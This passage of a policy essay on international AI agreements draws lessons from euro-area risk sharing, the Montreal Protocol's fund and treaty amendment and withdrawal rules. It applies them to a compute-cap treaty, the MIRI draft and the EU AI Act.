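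Jürgen von Hagen objected in 1992 that this figure includes money that goes to poor states every year, whether or not a shock has hit them. He estimated that the part that responds to shocks is no more than 10 cents. Kenen reports that several later studies put it at about 20 cents. He considers von Hagen's distinction rather arbitrary, because a region can take years to recover, and its lower taxes in the meantime look like permanent redistribution.

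*Channels of Interstate Risk Sharing* (Asdrubali, Sorensen and Yosha, 1996) also covers private channels. People in a state hit by a shock still receive dividends from companies elsewhere, and they can borrow or draw on savings. *Risk sharing in the euro area* (Cimadomo, 2022), an article for the European Central Bank, applies a similar breakdown to eleven euro members.

| Estimate | Area | Common budget covers | Capital and credit markets cover |
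|---|---|---|---|
| Sala-i-Martin and Sachs | United States | 4.0 billion | not estimated |
| von Hagen | United States | at most 1.0 billion | not estimated |
| Asdrubali and colleagues | United States | 1.3 billion | 6.2 billion |
| Cimadomo | Euro area | almost nothing | 3 to 4 billion |

The first two rows concern income after tax and the last two concern consumption, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the American federal budget probably covers between a tenth and a fifth of a regional loss, much less than the MacDougall group had thought. Private markets provide most of the cushioning in the United States, and Europe's private markets lag further behind than the debate about budgets suggests. The European figure for credit also includes rescue loans from other governments.

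Insurance of this kind need not favour poor countries. In an example from Sala-i-Martin and Sachs, a rich country earns 1,000 and a poor one 500. Both pay 10% of their income into a common pool and receive fixed sums of 100 and 50, so at first neither gains or loses. The next year the rich country's income falls to 900 and the poor one's rises to 600. The rich country now pays in 90 and the poor one 60, but they still receive 100 and 50, so the poor country has in effect sent 10 to the rich one.

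A government could instead borrow in bad years and repay in good ones. But its own taxpayers have to repay the debt, and some of them may move away first. Lenders may also refuse to lend when the government most needs to borrow. The Delors committee warned of that risk, saying that investors' opinions of a government "tend to change abruptly". Until the financial crisis, investors charged weaker euro members barely half a percentage point more interest than Germany. At the worst of the crisis, they sometimes charged over five points more.

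### Weak banks and weak governments

The interest rates rose so far partly because banks and governments could weaken each other. Banks hold a lot of their own government's bonds, and regulators treated these as risk-free, so banks needed no capital against them. Governments stand behind their banks because no government can let its people lose their deposits.

A country's banks might own government bonds worth 30% of its yearly output. If investors begin to doubt that the government can repay and the bonds lose a fifth of their value, the banks lose an amount equal to 6% of output. The government borrows that amount to rescue them. Its debt is now higher, so investors doubt it more, the bonds fall again, and the banks need another rescue. The loop can also start with bank losses that force the government to borrow for a rescue.

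Ireland's crisis started with its banks. The government's debt was only about a quarter of annual output in 2007. After a property crash, it guaranteed the banks' debts in 2008 and eventually put about 64 billion euros into the banks, nearly 40% of a year's output. By late 2010 the government needed a rescue itself.

Cyprus's banks lost about 4.5 billion euros, close to a quarter of the country's output, when Greece cut what it owed private bondholders in 2012. A year later Cyprus also needed a rescue.

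American states do not face this danger. When Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history, the federal deposit insurer took it over and sold it, and the state of Washington owed the bank's depositors nothing. Euro members moved partway toward such a system in 2014, when the European Central Bank began supervising their largest banks, but ten years later they had still not agreed on common deposit insurance.

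### Did the missing budget cause the crisis?

Cohen accepts that overspending, reckless banks and the American housing crash all contributed to the euro crisis, but argues that the underlying cause was the lack of any reliable way for members to share losses. In his view, the United States relies on automatic transfers, limits on state deficits and a refusal to bail states out, while Europe adopted the deficit limits and the no-bailout rule without the transfers.

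However, this account does not predict where the crisis struck. According to VoxEU's *The Eurozone crisis*, Belgium and Italy entered it with public debts of about 100% of output and never needed a rescue programme, while Ireland and Spain, with debts below 40%, did. Many economists trace the crisis to private lending. In the decade before it, banks and investors in Germany, France and the Netherlands lent heavily to Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Greece. *The Eurozone crisis* reports that much of the money went into housing and government consumption, which could not earn enough to repay it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *German Wage Moderation and the Eurozone Crisis* rejects another popular explanation, that the southern countries had let their labour costs rise too far, but agrees that the trouble began with cross-border lending.

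Jones (2015), in *Getting the Story Right*, emphasises the moment when investors pulled their money out of a country's banks and government bonds and took it home. Martin and Philippon (2017), in *Inspecting the Mechanism*, estimate that countries could have stabilised employment by running tighter budgets during the boom, and that stricter limits on lending and earlier action by the central bank would have made the recession significantly milder. Tighter budgets would have been hard to achieve, because Spain and Ireland already had surpluses in 2006 and few finance ministers could have persuaded voters to accept larger ones as insurance against an unexpected crash.

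A fiscal union on the American scale would not have prevented the lending boom, since the United States had a housing bubble despite its federal budget. It would not have done much for Greece either. If federal money had offset 13% of the loss, the share that Asdrubali and colleagues estimate for the United States, it would have made up only about three of the 25 percentage points of output that Greece lost. A common fund for failing banks would have mattered more, especially in Ireland, and it would have needed common money behind it. The lack of a common budget did not start the crisis, but one part of such a budget, a shared backstop for banks, would probably have kept a banking crisis from becoming a crisis of governments.

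### The case for leaving it out

The main argument against a common budget was moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a government can borrow for a programme worth 8 to it, with a 10% chance of a debt crisis that would cost it 100. The expected cost is 10, so it does not borrow. If it expects its partners to cover 40% of the damage, its own expected cost falls to 6 and it borrows. On average, the partners lose 4 and the union as a whole loses 2.

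American history supports the worry. The federal government took over the states' debts in 1790 and again after the War of 1812, and many states then borrowed heavily. When a depression followed the panic of 1837, Congress refused to help, and eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted. Most states later wrote balanced-budget rules into their constitutions or laws.

But this is an argument against bail-outs more than against insurance. A bail-out goes to a government that cannot pay its debts, so it rewards borrowing. Federal taxes and benefits respond to people's incomes, which a state government cannot easily lower on purpose, and they cover only part of a loss. Because the United States helps people directly and insures their bank deposits, it can let a state default. Europe had no such protection, so when Greece ran out of money, its partners would have had to put their own banks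 at risk to enforce the no-bail-out rule, and they were unwilling to do so.

Kenen partly disagrees with both camps. He argues that a monetary union does not require a fiscal union but works better with one. If the central bank keeps the union's total income steady, one member's loss equals the others' gain. The common budget therefore collects as much extra from the members that gain as it pays to the one that loses, and need not run up debt.

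The European Union has since begun to borrow jointly. The pandemic programme allowed the Commission to raise about 800 billion euros for grants and loans, most of it through a recovery facility that Cimadomo put at almost 724 billion in 2022. Governments added up to 150 billion for defence loans in 2025 and agreed that December to borrow 90 billion for Ukraine. The Union had roughly 700 billion euros of bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, about 4% of its yearly output, whereas the American federal government owes investors about a full year's output. Each European programme was a separate decision with a fixed purpose. The pandemic borrowing ends in 2026, and no money will go automatically to the next country that suffers a shock.

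### How the Montreal Protocol gained a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did acquire its missing part early. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but little money. China and India, which were planning to produce far more of these chemicals for refrigerators, refused to join on those terms, and without them the ozone layer would have gone on thinning. The United States at first opposed a new fund, fearing it would set a precedent for climate change, but gave way in June 1990. Shortly afterward, the parties met in London and created the Multilateral Fund, with a first budget of 160 million dollars for three years and another 80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

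The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a safer chemical. Rich countries contribute, and a committee with seven members from rich countries and seven from developing ones chooses the projects. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. The London text also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on receiving the money. So when the parties later tightened the limits through the protocol's adjustment procedure, they already had a way to pay for the change.

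Paying people to stop a harmful activity can encourage more of it. A separate scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty paid factories, mostly in China and India, to destroy a potent greenhouse gas called HFC-23. The payments far exceeded the cost of destroying the gas, and some plants appear to have made more of it to collect them. The European Union stopped accepting those credits in 2013. The Multilateral Fund had guarded against this kind of incentive by refusing to pay for converting any factory capacity installed after July 1995.

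The ozone fund succeeded under unusually favorable conditions. Safer chemicals were available or nearly so, and the cost of switching was modest and could be estimated by engineers. An AI treaty would have to compensate states for forgone profits and military advantages, which no engineer can estimate. The sums are also far larger. Governments promised the Fund $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year, while OpenAI alone took in about $13 billion in 2025. A cap would not eliminate all of that revenue, but even a tenth of it is about four times the Fund's yearly budget.

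### Sharing the costs of an AI agreement

Nobody has designed a Multilateral Fund for AI, although several proposals cover parts of it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of 3 billion dollars to build skills, data and computing power in developing countries. At 2025 prices that would buy fewer than 100,000 H100 chips, about half as many processors as xAI had at its Memphis site that year. The fund would be voluntary and would not require recipients to accept any limit, so it might reduce inequality without giving states a reason to stay in a treaty.

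In a 2025 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, Claire Dennis and colleagues distinguished between sharing chips and other inputs, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the proceeds. For a treaty that caps training, access to finished systems is the most natural thing to offer in return, because it gives a country medical or scientific tools without the means to train a dangerous model. However, the company that runs a system can switch it off. A country that gave up its own laboratories in return for access would then be in a weak bargaining position, like the chef who trains before settling terms with the yacht's owner. The London text suggests making the country's obligations depend on continued access.

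Compensation for harm has attracted more legal work. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that national liability law cannot handle AI systems built in one country and adapted in another that cause harm in a third. She finds useful elements in vaccine-injury schemes, nuclear liability treaties and environmental agreements, such as pooled funds and strict liability, which makes an operator pay without proof of fault. She notes that vaccines benefit everyone, which helps to justify public compensation for the few they injure, but that it is less clear why taxpayers should insure a private AI company. She proposes no specific institution because she doubts that rival powers would agree on one.

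The example agreement has no way to share costs. Suppose the cap costs the United States 60 a year, because its companies lead, and costs China 20 and the other forty states 10 in total. Suppose the lower risk of disaster is worth 40 to the United States, 40 to China and 50 to the rest. Together the parties gain 40, but the United States loses 20 and will not sign, or will sign and leave. The others could pay it anything between 20 and 60, which would cover its loss and still leave them better off as a group.

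No Chinese government would send cash to Washington, and few of the forty would want to subsidise the world's richest country. Compensation would have to take another form, such as lower tariffs, a larger share of the approved training runs below the cap, or a jointly funded research centre in the United States. Governments are bad at such exchanges, as Maggi found in trade, so a package that everyone accepts at signing will be hard to revise when circumstances change.

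A formula would help with that, and the pool devised by Sala-i-Martin and Sachs could supply one, with AI revenue in place of national income. Suppose American companies earn 1,000 and Chinese companies 500 in the year of signing. Each government pays in 10% of its companies' revenue, and the United States takes out a fixed 100 and China a fixed 50, so no money changes hands at first. If better algorithms later make America's stock of chips less valuable, as in shock A, and revenues move to 900 and 600, China pays the United States 10. That covers only a tenth of the American loss, but it needs no new negotiation, and the low rate leaves each government with good reason to look after its own industry.

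The pool would require each government to trust the other's accounts, and revenue is a poor measure of military advantage, which is probably what both care about most. The pool also fails when both lose revenue at once. If revenues fall to 900 and 400, the parties pay in 130 and are owed 150. An AI agreement has no central bank to hold the total steady, as Kenen's union does, so its text would have to say that all payments shrink in proportion.

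Shock C, in which an agent attacks hospitals in six countries, calls for a fund that already has money in it. The technical body's register of chips is a simple basis for contributions. A levy of 100 dollars a year on each of ten million chips would raise a billion dollars a year. The levy would be about 0.3% of the price of an H100, and the owners of the chips would pay it, which partly answers Tran's objection about taxpayers. It would not cover every loss. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that a faulty software update sent out by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost the largest American companies alone 5.4 billion dollars.

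The fund could also make governments careless about supervising their own companies. To counter that, the state where the company is based could pay the first part of any claim, and a larger part if it had refused to order a shutdown. The hospitals should not have to wait while governments argue about who pays. The international funds for oil spills can compensate victims first and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. An AI fund could do the same, provided its staff could pay claims without a vote of the Executive Council.

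## Adjustment: changing the rules without a new treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could agree quickly on deeper cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals because the 1987 text already contained a procedure for changing its limits. The Multilateral Fund helped poorer countries afford those cuts. When a treaty has no adjustment procedure, parties that discover a limit is wrong have to negotiate and ratify a new text or put up with the old one.

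### Amendments, adjustments and their neighbours

An amendment changes a treaty's text and normally binds only the states that ratify the change. An adjustment changes a number, a list or a technical rule through a simpler procedure set out in the treaty, usually without fresh ratification. The parties to the Montreal Protocol used both at their London meeting on 29 June 1990. Their adjustments, which sped up cuts in chemicals already on the list, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the US Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added new chemicals and created the fund, needed twenty ratifications and took effect in August 1992, only for the states that had ratified it.

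Reinterpretation changes how the parties or a court read a treaty without changing its words. In 2014 NATO's members agreed that a cyberattack could count as an armed attack under their 1949 treaty, and no parliament had to vote on it. Reinterpretation works only when the wording allows the new reading, so it could not lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 10^23.

Some treaties provide for meetings at fixed intervals to review how the agreement is working. A review can persuade governments to change a rule, but it doesn't change the rule by itself. The parties to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have met every five years since 1975 but, as Scher and colleagues point out, have never amended it.

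A treaty can also expire on a set date, so the parties have to renegotiate if they want to keep it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. It lapsed on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

Finally, states can begin with a framework convention, which sets general aims and leaves the more demanding obligations to later protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required states to cooperate but did not oblige them to cut any particular chemical. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so states can join the framework without joining its protocols. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol.

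### When uncertain states choose a fixed term

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that states are often willing to commit to an agreement only because it has an expiry date, though such a date may look like a sign of weak commitment. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how the gains will be divided until they have tried it.

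In the simplest version of the model, two states can sign one agreement for two periods, or sign for one period, look at the results and then negotiate the second. They start with the same beliefs and revise them as results come in. Both are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower average gain if it were more certain. Each negotiation involves some loss, and so does breaking a promise.

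Suppose two states must choose between signing an agreement for two periods and renegotiating it after the first. The agreement yields 100 in each period, and they intend to share it equally. Once the rules are in use, the first state is equally likely to end up with 80 or with 20, and the second gets the rest. If each state values a gain at its square root, a common way to represent risk aversion, this gamble is worth the same as a certain 45, because the average of √80 and √20 is √45. Renegotiating would give each a certain 50 in the second period, so it is worthwhile if it costs each state less than 5. If the possible shares were 60 and 40, the gamble would be worth about 49.5, and the states would do better to sign for both periods unless renegotiation cost each of them less than about 0.5.

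Koremenos's other variable is noise, meaning changes in the results that have nothing to do with the agreement. If a recession or a good harvest also moves the figures, neither state can tell after one period whether the rules or luck produced the 80. They would then go through a renegotiation without knowing what to correct. Greater noise therefore favours a long term, while greater uncertainty about the agreement favours a short one.

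The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the model. Some governments feared that it would obstruct European integration or hold back civilian nuclear industries. They accepted it for 25 years with regular reviews, found that their worst fears were groundless, and extended it indefinitely in 1995. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) gives the 1962 International Coffee Agreement as another case. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers, whose harvests were growing fast, wanted room to expand. A fixed term settled the dispute because each side knew the quotas would be renegotiated. The parties revised them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

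Koremenos also randomly sampled 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, and more than half had a fixed term. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* reported an earlier test on a random sample, in which fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was high and less common where renegotiating was difficult.

In the model, states renegotiate to account for what they have learned, but not for shifts in power between them. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow more powerful loses something by accepting terms that make an agreement hard to leave. An American or Chinese government that expected to lead in AI could ask for a short agreement for that reason, and the other would have reason to refuse.

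Noise would also make an AI agreement hard to evaluate. If three years pass under a training cap without a disaster, the cap may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. The parties can much more easily measure how capable a model they can train with a given amount of computation. A review could therefore establish that the cap had come to allow more capable models than when it was set, even if it could not establish how much good the cap had done.

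### How the ozone and chemical weapons treaties change their lists

Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can adjust the amount and timing of cuts in chemicals the protocol already controls. They can also adjust the score it gives each chemical for the damage it does. They base these adjustments on assessments that expert panels prepare at least every four years. A proposal must reach every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

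At first, the states in that majority also had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest consumers could block changes. The London amendment, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other countries.

An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the United Nations sends official notice. A state that cannot accept the new limit has to leave the protocol. In December 1995 the parties lowered a ceiling on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which industry was using as a temporary substitute for more harmful chemicals. The operative text of *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "three point one" with "two point eight". The United Nations' *Adoption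 of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date the change would bind all parties, eight months after the meeting. The parties have always reached consensus on adjustments, but a delegation that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

The procedure cannot extend controls to a new chemical. When the parties decided to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer, they needed an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali in 2016, and it took effect in 2019. The United States did not ratify it until 2022.

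The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows technical changes to its annexes without a vote of all parties if none of them objects. The convention's 41-member Executive Council examines each proposal and sends all parties a recommendation, which stands unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after they receive notice of it. Amending the main articles is harder, because the parties must hold a special conference at which no state votes against the change, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it.

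The parties first used this route to add chemicals to their lists after attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents that October, and Russia then made its own proposal. The conference adopted both in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

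Novichok weapons were already illegal during those twenty months because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. The drafters also made sure the easier amendment procedure could not be used to change the rules on challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice on another's territory. Governments had fought hardest over those rules and did not want them reopened through a technical procedure.

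### What a survey of environmental treaties found

Few treaties go as far as the Montreal Protocol. In *Treaty amendment procedures*, Bélanger and Morin (2023) examined 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. Only 335 contain a procedure for changing the text or its annexes. The others fall back on general treaty law, under which a change normally needs every party's agreement and binds only the states that accept it. Treaties with a procedure had been amended 1.42 times on average, and those without one 0.10 times. Some of that difference probably arises because drafters include a procedure when they already expect changes.

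Bélanger and Morin sort all but a few of the 491 procedures in the 335 treaties into four types, according to how much power a single state keeps.

| Type | Can one state block a change for everyone? | Can one state stay under the old rule? | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Yes | No | 33.8% | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Yes, when the parties adopt it | Yes | 20.4% | 0.62 |
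| Soft majority | No | Yes | 39.3% | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | No | No, it must accept or leave | 6.1% | 1.40 |

More than half of the procedures give each state a veto, and that share has not changed noticeably over the decades. The soft majority is the most common type and the one that parties use most, since a reluctant state can let a change pass without being bound by it. As a result, parties to the same treaty end up with different obligations. The parties to the 2001 Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, for example, had added 20 substances to the original 12. Australia had accepted none of them, India eight and China eleven.

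Opting out may be tolerable with pesticides, because a country that bans one gains something even if others don't, but it would ruin a training cap. If the parties to the example agreement lowered the cap tenfold and the United States kept the old one, China would have little reason to accept the new one. A cap must therefore bind every party, so the remaining options are the hard veto and the hard majority.

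States seldom let a majority bind parties that object where much is at stake. Only 16 procedures could bind a state that objects and remains a party, and most of these concern minor matters. The Montreal adjustments are a rare exception. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground also allows a majority to bind the rest, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each kept a veto. When other parties tried in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States made clear it would block the change, and the effort failed.

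Bélanger and Morin find that vetoes are most common in treaties with few members and very unequal power, and in treaties that include the United States or Russia. China is more often party to treaties with a soft majority, partly because it tends to join treaties with many members. The United States, at least, would probably demand a veto over any change to an AI cap.

### The euro's treaties

The euro's founders chose a hard veto over treaty changes. An ordinary revision requires all EU governments to agree on a text and every member state to ratify it, in some countries after a referendum. French and Dutch voters rejected one major revision in 2005, and Irish voters rejected its replacement, the Lisbon Treaty, in 2008 before accepting it in a second vote. Lisbon took effect in December 2009, just as the Greek crisis was beginning, and few governments wanted to start another revision.

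However, the Lisbon Treaty had introduced a simplified revision procedure, which can change the EU's internal policies without the usual conference of governments but cannot give the Union new powers. In March 2011 government leaders used it to add two sentences to the treaties, allowing the euro members to create a permanent rescue fund and requiring strict conditions for its loans. The change still needed unanimity and approval in every member state. The Czech Republic approved it last, and it took effect in May 2013.

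By then the fund had been running for seven months. The euro members had set it up under a separate treaty, which could take effect once states providing 90% of the capital had ratified it. The EU's Court of Justice had meanwhile ruled that they could do this without revising the EU treaties. Requiring near-unanimity among the contributing states was faster than requiring every EU member to agree, though the court's reading of the existing treaties did as much to make this possible.

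The treaties also contained something close to an adjustment clause for the limits on deficits and debt, the best-known numbers in the system. Finance ministers can replace the protocol that sets these limits without asking national parliaments to ratify the change, but only unanimously. Neither limit has changed since 1992. Removing the need for ratification does little to make rules adaptable if every state keeps its veto.

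### How the EU can update the AI Act

The AI Act is a law, so the European Parliament and the ministers of the member states can change it by majority. They also delegated some changes to the Commission. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when necessary to keep up with technological advances, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

The Commission consults national experts and adopts the new figure. Parliament and the ministers then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. If neither objects, the figure becomes law in all 27 countries. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block a change, and the ministers need a qualified majority, roughly 55% of the states with 65% of the population. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes. Under the euro's rules, one government can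 stop a change by withholding its consent, whereas a delegated change to the AI Act takes effect unless a large coalition opposes it.

The Commission can also respond to shock A by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This lets it act on one small model that turns out to be dangerous without waiting for a new threshold.

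The Commission can add uses to the Act's list of high-risk AI systems, but only within eight areas that the legislators chose, such as employment and policing. It cannot add to the list of banned practices or change the dates when duties begin, and those dates were the first part of the Act to cause trouble.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 Parliament and the ministers agreed to postpone most of the rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. Changing the dates required new legislation because the drafters, who had foreseen that a compute threshold would become outdated, had not provided for delays in their own preparations. Legislators acted within months when governments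 and companies wanted relief, but there is no sign yet that they would be as quick to tighten the Act.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention contains no numbers that could become outdated. As Hoxtell explains in the report for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), the negotiators attached its obligations to activities involving AI and their effects on people rather than to particular technologies. Someone whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to challenge the outcome, whether the system is a simple scoring program or a future agent. The negotiators modeled this approach on the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which is still in use because it did not depend on the technology of its day.

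The drawback of this flexibility is that governments will write the principles into national law in different ways, and the Council's method for assessing an AI system's impact, called HUDERIA, is voluntary. A Conference of the Parties will discuss questions of interpretation and may propose additions, but the parties will not decide its working rules until the treaty is in force. Hoxtell expects the states that ratify early to have the most say.

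The convention's text should seldom need changing, but it is hard to amend because every party must accept a formal amendment. Its members would mostly adapt it by reinterpreting it. Shock A would not make the convention obsolete, but only because the convention never limited training. If its members wanted a cap on training, they would have to add one in a protocol and persuade states to ratify it.

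### The MIRI draft and shock A

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets numerical thresholds and provides a fast way to change them. The head of its technical body proposes changes to definitions and safeguards, and each member of the Executive Council can veto them. If delay would be dangerous, the head can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the limits on research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block that approval.

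The technical body can learn when a threshold has become too high by testing models that developers train legally below the cap. Larger revisions of the text need consensus in the Council, and all parties meet every three years to review the agreement. Scher and colleagues chose three years instead of the five customary in arms control because AI changes quickly, and they suggest even three may be too long.

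The arithmetic of shock A supports them. If the threefold yearly improvement continues, a run at the example agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP after three years will match one that needed 27 times as much computation on the first day. If each year instead brings two years' worth of that improvement, the computation needed will fall ninefold a year, and the factor after three years will be 729.

| Years since signing | Threefold a year: a run at the cap equals | Cap needed to stand still | Ninefold a year: a run at the cap equals | Cap needed to stand still |
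|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 7.3 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^21 |

By the parties' first three-yearly review, the cap would thus have loosened by a factor of 27 or more. Under a slower procedure, the cap would loosen more before a change took effect. Counting six months' notice, the London adjustments of 1990 took about 14 months and the London amendment about 31. If the cap loosened threefold a year, it would loosen nearly fourfold in the time the adjustments took and about eighteenfold in the time the amendment took. At ninefold a year, the factors would be about 14 and more than 300.

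The obvious remedy is to let the cap fall automatically each year. Because algorithms also improve in jumps, as they did with the transformer, the technical body would have to correct the rate after each round of tests. But a falling cap soon becomes hard to enforce by inspection. The MIRI draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and such a group can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. In the third year, it could reach the lowered cap in about four weeks if algorithms improve threefold a year, or in a single day if they improve ninefold. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller groups of chips, which Scher and colleagues think becomes difficult below about 100 chips. Adjusting the cap would work for some years, after which the parties would have to restrict research as well or accept that the cap no longer works.

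### Capture, drift and loosening

Companies and governments have reason to influence a body that can change rules quickly. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models and employ most of the people who understand it, so a technical body could come to see the risks as they do. The Montreal Protocol limits this danger by having expert panels assess the evidence and governments vote. The MIRI draft lets the technical body run its own tests, so it need not rely on companies' claims. The draft offers much less protection against capture by the two Council members, whose inspectors must approve every sizeable training run. A Montreal-style double majority, requiring separate majorities among the leading AI powers and the other states, would reduce the two members' control over the cap, but neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to accept one.

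Adjustment also raises a question of consent, because a country may become bound by a number its parliament never ratified. In 2006, for example, a federal appeals court in Washington held that it could not enforce the Montreal parties' decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide as American law, partly because Congress had not approved them.

The usual reply is that parliaments consented to the procedure when they ratified the treaty. That is convincing if the treaty limits the procedure to a few numbers and gives every state a vote, as the Montreal Protocol does. It is much less convincing for the MIRI draft, where the Council can rewrite any article if its members agree. The other parties can recommend changes and attend reviews but cannot vote, and a state that left would have to give up its large groups of AI chips. The example agreement could limit the problem by letting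 the technical body move the cap only within a fixed range, say between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and requiring an amendment to go beyond it.

The postponement of the AI Act's rules illustrates a different worry, that governments will use an easy procedure to relax a rule when it becomes burdensome. Scher and colleagues address this by requiring every Council member to agree before a threshold can rise. But any member can also veto lowering a threshold for more than thirty days. In shock A the cap loosens by itself, so a government that prefers a weaker cap only has to withhold its agreement.

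The rule for tightening therefore needs to differ from the rule for loosening. In the example agreement, the technical body could lower the cap by itself, but only the United States and China together could raise it again. The AI Act has a mild version of this asymmetry, because the Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list only if overall protection does not fall. Governments would have reason to fear such a rule, since the technical body might lower the cap on weak evidence and one rival could then keep it there. They might respond by insisting on a very high initial cap. Koremenos's reasoning suggests a compromise in which each reduction would lapse after two years unless the technical body renewed it on the basis of new tests. The body would have to keep justifying a low cap, but no government could remove one by refusing to vote.

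## Exit: withdrawal, and the euro's lack of a way out

A government that dislikes a lowered cap and cannot veto it may decide to leave. The example agreement has no article on leaving, and the euro's founders wrote none. Without one, general law and the parties' bargaining strength determine whether a member can leave and on what terms.

### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

Withdrawal is one state's lawful departure from a treaty, which normally continues among the others. Expulsion is the removal of a member against its will, as when the Council of Europe excluded Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. Suspension temporarily frees one or more parties from performing the treaty, which stays in existence. Termination ends the treaty for everyone. A treaty between two states terminates when either withdraws, but one with many members can continue even if fewer remain than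 it needed to enter into force.

Unlike a state that breaks the rules, a state that withdraws announces its departure, gives up its vote and has no further duties under the treaty once the departure takes effect. It still has to answer for earlier violations.

The general rules for leaving a treaty are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which the United States has never ratified but largely accepts as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that leaves on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice.

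Some states have left organizations whose charters did not provide for withdrawal. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes how the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization and Indonesia left the United Nations. All of them returned within a few years and agreed to treat their absence as a pause in participation, and such states often paid part of the dues they had missed. Many lawyers read this as proof that the departures were unlawful. Helfer adds that it may also show the limits of barring withdrawal as a way to keep states cooperating.

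Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Courts apply the rule strictly. Hungary invoked it to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing the end of communism, the project's falling value and new knowledge about the environment. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997.

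Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a non-party catching up in AI could meet these conditions. That is shock B, but a party to the example agreement would struggle to show that it meets them. The drafters evidently foresaw the danger, since article 5 bans chip exports to non-parties. The non-party's progress also wouldn't change the parties' duties, only reduce what they gain by performing them. The party would have to send its reasons to the others and normally wait three months for objections. If the dispute went to conciliation, the conciliators could only recommend a settlement.

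Under Article 60, if one party commits a serious breach, the others can unanimously end the treaty in their relations with it, which is the closest the general rules come to expulsion. A single party can also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret training above the cap probably would. Neither remedy applies to shock B, because a state that never joined cannot breach the agreement.

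### The euro and Article 50

The European treaties had no provision for leaving the Union until December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty added Article 50. A state that wants to leave notifies the other governments, and the two sides negotiate the terms. If they reach no agreement, membership ends two years after the notice unless all the governments agree to extend the talks. Article 50 does not mention the euro.

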